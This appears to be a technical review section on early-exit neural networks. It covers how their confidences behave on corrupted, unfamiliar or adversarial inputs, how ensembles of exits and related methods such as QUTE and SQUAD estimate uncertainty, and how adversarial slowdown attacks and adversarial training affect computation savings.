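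## What do the exits report on unfamiliar, corrupted or hostile inputs?

A developer who calibrates exits, builds prediction sets or chooses a guaranteed threshold assumes that new inputs will resemble the held-out data. But a camera lens may fog up, an electrode may slip, or a network trained on animals may receive a photograph of a truck. The exits still give confidences for such inputs, often far too high. An attacker can also alter an input so that confidence stays too low for the network to stop early.

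### Why calibration fails when the inputs change

Temperature scaling adjusts an exit's confidence using only its logits. Suppose an exit is right on 90% of the clear photographs to which it gives 90% confidence. If fog halves its accuracy but leaves the logits about the same, the exit still reports about 90% confidence but is right only 45% of the time. The developer could fit a new temperature to foggy photographs, but they would need labels, and snow may need a different temperature.

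Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, measured the problem on CIFAR-10, using residual networks with one to four stacks of layers. The corruptions included fog, blur and noise.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stack | 72% | 0.034 | 20% | 0.280 |
| 2 stacks | 78% | 0.032 | 21% | 0.252 |
| 3 stacks | 87% | 0.037 | 27% | 0.253 |
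| 4 stacks | 89% | 0.056 | 25% | 0.426 |

The largest network got only 25% of the corrupted images right, but its average confidence on them was about 68%, assuming it was overconfident at every level. The smaller networks were less overconfident. Fog reduced average confidence by 30% in the one-stack network but only 11% in the four-stack network, while random noise reduced it by 7% and 13%, respectively. Combining shallow and deep predictions might therefore help with both kinds of corruption. However, these were separate networks, and an early exit on a deep network may behave differently from a small network trained alone.

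Changed inputs can also lower the ECE by making an underconfident network less accurate, as probably happened with clip art in Kubaty and colleagues' tests.

### What disagreement between exits can reveal

All the exits learn from the same labels, so they mostly agree on familiar inputs. They may disagree on other kinds of input, because training does not require them to agree there and they use features from different depths. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a review, treats such disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge.

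One way to measure the disagreement is to subtract the exits' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction:

disagreement = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ)

Here H is the entropy and pₘ is the prediction of exit m. The table applies this to an invented network with two exits and two classes, "cat" and "dog".

| Case | "Cat" at exit 1 | "Cat" at exit 2 | Average | Disagreement |
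|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exits disagree | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Both exits are unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both exits mistake a dog for a cat | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.005 |

When two exits disagree, averaging their predictions can lower the confidence to 55%, even though each exit was at least 80% confident. The average can be similar when both exits make the same uncertain prediction, but the disagreement is then zero, which suggests that the image is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. When both exits make the same mistake with high confidence, the average is also wrong with high confidence, and the error can't be detected from their disagreement.

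Exits of one network are particularly at risk of making the same mistakes. A deep exit builds on the features that the shallow exits use, so if the first layers lose the outline of an animal in fog, no later layer can recover it. Suppose each of two exits misclassifies 20% of foggy images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the images, but if they always failed together, both would be wrong on 20%. Separately trained networks start from different random weights and share no layers, so their errors should overlap less, though they aren't independent either because the networks learn from the same data.

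The difference in depth partly makes up for the shared layers. In *Robust and Efficient Uncertainty Aware Biosignal Classification via Early Exit Ensembles*, Campbell, Qendro and colleagues (2022) measured how far each prediction was from the average in a network that reads brain signals, and found that the exits disagreed about as much as separately trained networks of different depths. They conclude that varying the depth makes predictions more diverse. But exits can also disagree because the shallow ones are inaccurate, so more disagreement does not always mean a better warning.

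### Averaging all the exits

Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, treat the exits as an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Every exit has the same weight, and the network always runs to the end, so the method uses less computation than running several networks but no less than running one. Meronen and colleagues use a computation-weighted average that is available at every exit, so the network can still stop early.

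Equal weights make weak early heads a problem, so the early heads get an extra layer. In Qendro (2022), *Efficient, robust and uncertainty aware mobile health*, a doctoral thesis that describes the method in more detail, the width of this layer at exit i is

Kᵢ = (√(1 + γ))^(B − i) · K_B

B is the number of blocks in the backbone, K_B is the number of features in the last block and γ sets how quickly the heads widen towards the input. With 10 blocks, 512 final features and γ = 0.2, the head after block 8 has 614 features and the head after block 2 has 1,062.

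Campbell and colleagues compared five exits with five separately trained networks on heart (ECG) and brain (EEG) recordings. The times are averages per prediction on a laptop processor.

| Task | ECE, one network | ECE, five networks | ECE, five exits | Time, five networks | Time, five exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heartbeats | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 6.7 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 21.4 ms | 4.2 ms |
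| Eye movements in EEG | 0.109 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 62.9 ms | 11.5 ms |

The exits matched or beat the separate networks on familiar data while taking about a fifth to a third of the time, although some differences in ECE are smaller than the variation between test splits.

Qendro then gave the heartbeat and seizure networks heart and brain recordings from different datasets, and gave a network trained on skin lesions everyday photographs from CIFAR-10. A single network without exits had an average confidence of 99% on these inputs. The early-exit ensemble had the highest entropy on all three, exceeding the best alternative by 38% on heartbeats, 34% on brain signals and 77% on photographs. Five separate networks did poorly on the unfamiliar brain signals, with an average confidence of 94%.

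The exits reported more uncertainty on average, but these averages don't show how often a threshold would catch an unfamiliar input without also rejecting familiar ones. The photographs were an easy test because they looked nothing like skin lesions. Separately trained networks of different depths did badly on two of the three tasks, so varied depth alone does not explain the result. Qendro suggests that joint training helps because the exits share useful features from the backbone.

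Campbell and colleagues also tested the exits on damaged versions of familiar brain signals. They masked parts of the seizure recordings to imitate a loose electrode, and clipped the peaks of the eye-movement recordings to imitate an overloaded amplifier. The exits had a higher F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, than every alternative at every level of damage. Their probabilities had the best Brier score on the clipped signals, but on the masked ones they did no better than separate networks until more than 40% of the data was masked.

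### Learning how much each depth should count

Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use learned weights instead of equal ones. They treat the right depth for the network as unknown and learn a probability αᵢ for each depth i. The prediction is the weighted average

p(y | x) = Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(y | x)

Training maximises

Σₙ Σᵢ αᵢ log pᵢ(yₙ | xₙ) − Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

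The first term favours depths that predict the training labels well. The second keeps the weights close to a prior β, which gives every depth equal weight.

Antorán and colleagues also tried maximising the likelihood of the data directly, without a separate set of weights α. Almost all the weight then went to one depth. A depth with a slightly higher weight received larger gradients, so it improved faster and gained more weight. Separate weights that adapt more slowly than the network let several depths become useful before any one dominates. But the learned weights are the same for every input, so the network cannot give its shallow layers more weight when an image is foggy.

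One study tested a ResNet-50 that could predict from 13 depths and averaged those predictions. On handwritten digits rotated by more than 30 degrees, every method quickly lost accuracy, but this network was among the least overconfident. On CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, it was the most robust method that used a single network, though five separately trained networks were clearly better at every level of corruption. At the highest level, its log loss matched that of about 1.8 separate networks. It needed about 2% more time than an ordinary network and was ten times faster than the five networks, counting the time to load them into memory.

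Ensembles of separate networks with different depths did better than ensembles with a single depth, which supports the idea that varied depth helps. They also did better than the single network, suggesting that sharing layers reduces performance.

Antorán and colleagues also mixed CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers and let each method reject its most uncertain inputs. The separate networks again did best. The depth-averaged network was so underconfident on difficult CIFAR-10 images that its uncertainty didn't distinguish them from house numbers. Recalculating the depth weights exactly from the training data fixed this and moved the network to second place, but the recalculation required another pass through the training set and didn't improve results in the other experiments.

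The method also works for regression, where each depth predicts a number and the spread of these predictions adds to the variance. Antorán and colleagues trained it on 2 million flights to predict delays, then tested it on the next 100,000, which followed a different pattern. Its log loss matched that of the separate networks. Its typical error was slightly larger (34.7 compared with 34.3), and its outer intervals were about as well calibrated.

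### An ensemble for very small devices

Some sensors run on chips with only a few hundred kilobytes of memory, which is too little even for the wider heads of an early-exit ensemble. QUTE, the method of Ghanathe and Wilton, uses early exits only during training. It adds several small heads after the last layer and pairs each with an early exit. Before every training batch, it copies the weights of one layer from each early exit into the matching final head. This leads the heads to use different features even though they all read the same final layer. After training, the developer deletes the early exits, so the deployed network is no longer multi-exit and cannot stop early. The device averages the outputs of the final heads.

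On a chip with 256 kilobytes of storage, the CIFAR-10 version used 201 kilobytes and took 298 milliseconds per image, compared with 188 kilobytes and 291 milliseconds for the plain network. Neither an early-exit ensemble nor two separate networks fitted on the chip.

A device in the field has no labels to check its accuracy, so Ghanathe and Wilton tested whether low confidence could reveal a drop in accuracy. Their monitor averages the confidence of the last 100 predictions and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. An alarm counts as correct if accuracy over the same predictions is at least three standard deviations below normal. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for this test, which is 1 for a perfect alarm. The "unfamiliar" columns give the AUROC, which is the chance that a correctly classified familiar input has higher confidence than an unfamiliar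 one.

| Method | Alarm, digits | Alarm, speech | Unfamiliar, digits | Unfamiliar, speech | Unfamiliar, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Two separate networks | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| QUTE | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing for the digit network, new words for the speech network and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network. The plain digit network's score of 0.07 means that, in 93% of comparisons, it was more confident about a picture of clothing than about a digit it had classified correctly. QUTE and the early-exit ensemble avoided this failure, but they were compared with only two separate networks, whereas Antorán and colleagues used five.

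Temperature scaling did not work as well as copying weights. Ghanathe and Wilton trained the same heads without copying and fitted a temperature to them. On foggy digits, these heads had a median confidence of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for QUTE. The area under the alarm curve for digits fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

QUTE was poorly calibrated on a larger network trained on Tiny ImageNet. Its ECE on clean images was 0.282, compared with 0.032 for the early-exit ensemble and 0.115 for separate networks. It was still the best method there for raising an alarm when accuracy dropped. Its median confidence fell from 0.69 on clean images to 0.57 on corrupted ones, while that of a much better calibrated network with random dropout fell only from about 0.35 to 0.27. The larger fall made QUTE's confidence useful for detecting a drop in accuracy, even though its value was a poor guide to accuracy for a user.

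### A vote among several networks

SQUAD, the method of Gambella and colleagues, runs three networks in parallel that share no layers, each with its own early exits. At every exit, it collects the networks' predictions in order of how much computation each network needs, and stops when two match. If all three predictions differ, the input goes on to the next exit.

Agreement alone is not enough to stop. The method also computes a lower bound on the confidence of the networks that agree:

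lower bound = mean − t · s / √n

Here n is the number of agreeing networks, s is the standard deviation of their confidences and t comes from a standard statistical table. Computation stops if the bound exceeds a threshold. With three networks, voting always ends at the second matching vote, so n is 2 and t is 6.31. The bound is then the mean confidence minus about 3.16 times the difference between the two confidences. Confidences of 0.97 and 0.99 give a bound of 0.917, which fails a threshold of 0.95, while two confidences of 0.96 pass. To pass, the networks must therefore have similar confidences as well as the same answer. But two networks that are confidently wrong can pass too, and two values are too few for the bound to have much statistical meaning.

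The table compares SQUAD with an ensemble that always runs in full and with a single early-exit network. Operations are in millions per image. The count "until the answer" assumes that the networks run in parallel, so it indicates delay, while the total indicates energy use.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Operations until the answer | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full ensemble | 97.6% | 694 | 2,014 |
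| | SQUAD | 97.0% | 206 | 604 |
| | Single early-exit network | 95.4% | 213 | 213 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full ensemble | 85.5% | 694 | 2,014 |
| | SQUAD | 82.2% | 303 | 879 |
| | Single early-exit network | 79.3% | 312 | 312 |

SQUAD is less accurate than the full ensemble but has a much shorter delay. It is more accurate than the single network with a similar delay, but uses almost three times as much energy.

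The voting method of Gambella and colleagues had an ECE on CIFAR-100 below 0.01 for images that left at the first exit and 0.215 for those that reached the last. The last exit must classify the images on which the networks disagreed. Gambella and colleagues also report a lower overall ECE on CIFAR-10 than QUTE and the early-exit ensemble, but their figures for those two methods match the ones Ghanathe and Wilton obtained with a very small network, so the comparison doesn't show that voting caused the improvement.

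Gambella and colleagues tested only familiar images. Networks with separate layers should disagree more often on unfamiliar images, which would send them to later exits. But the last exit would still return a label, so a developer who wants a warning also has to report the disagreement.

More computation is not always useful for an uncertain input. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) studies tasks where a system must accept or reject each input based on its uncertainty. An input far above the rejection threshold will almost certainly be rejected, so running another network on it is wasteful. The paper's cascade of separate networks continues only for inputs in a window around the threshold. A window of 15 percentiles on either side lets 70% of inputs stop after the first network, including the most uncertain ones, which an ordinary exit threshold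 would send through every network.

### Inputs that prevent early exits

An attacker can use the confidence threshold to waste computation. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, showed that imperceptible changes to an image can keep confidence low at every exit, so that the network runs all its layers. They plotted the share of images that had exited against the computation used, and measured the savings as the area under this curve. The area is close to 1 if most images exit very early and 0 if none exit before the end. They set the thresholds so that early exits reduced the network's accuracy by at most 5%.

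| Network and data | Savings, clean | Savings, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |

Attacks designed only to cause mistakes did not delay the network's exit and often made it stop sooner, because they produced wrong answers with high confidence.

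The damage can be greater when a phone or sensor runs the first exit and sends uncertain images to a distant server. Without an attack, MSDNet's first exit sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96%, and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds. An attack can't make the network run more than all its layers and heads, so a system with enough capacity to run every input in full will keep working, but it will lose the savings from exiting early.

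In these attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the network and made a separate change to each image. Applying a single change to every image reduced the savings by only 3% to 9% in MSDNet and 12% to 21% in the other networks. Changes designed for one network also had a weaker effect on another. Those made for MSDNet lowered VGG-16's savings from 0.77 to 0.63, while MSDNet was hardly affected by changes made for VGG-16.

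Meronen and colleagues link the vulnerability to poor uncertainty estimates. Better calibration on clean images would not necessarily remove it, because low confidence is appropriate when an attack has made the exits wrong. Hong and colleagues also made a version of the attack that kept accuracy at 81% while reducing the savings to 0.02. The confidences were then far too low, and someone monitoring only accuracy would see little sign of an attack.

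The main defence tested was adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Training VGG-16 on images altered to cause mistakes raised the savings under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32, but it lowered the savings on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, and accuracy from 89% to 72%. Training instead on images altered to slow the network down kept the clean savings at 0.74 and raised the savings under attack to 0.44, with the same loss of accuracy, but gave little protection against attacks that cause mistakes. Training on both kinds of image brought the savings back down to 0.61 on clean images and 0.33 under attack.

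Hong and colleagues suggest watching for users whose inputs continue past the early exits unusually often. This monitoring needs no labels, but it cannot distinguish an attacker from a user whose camera lens is fogged.
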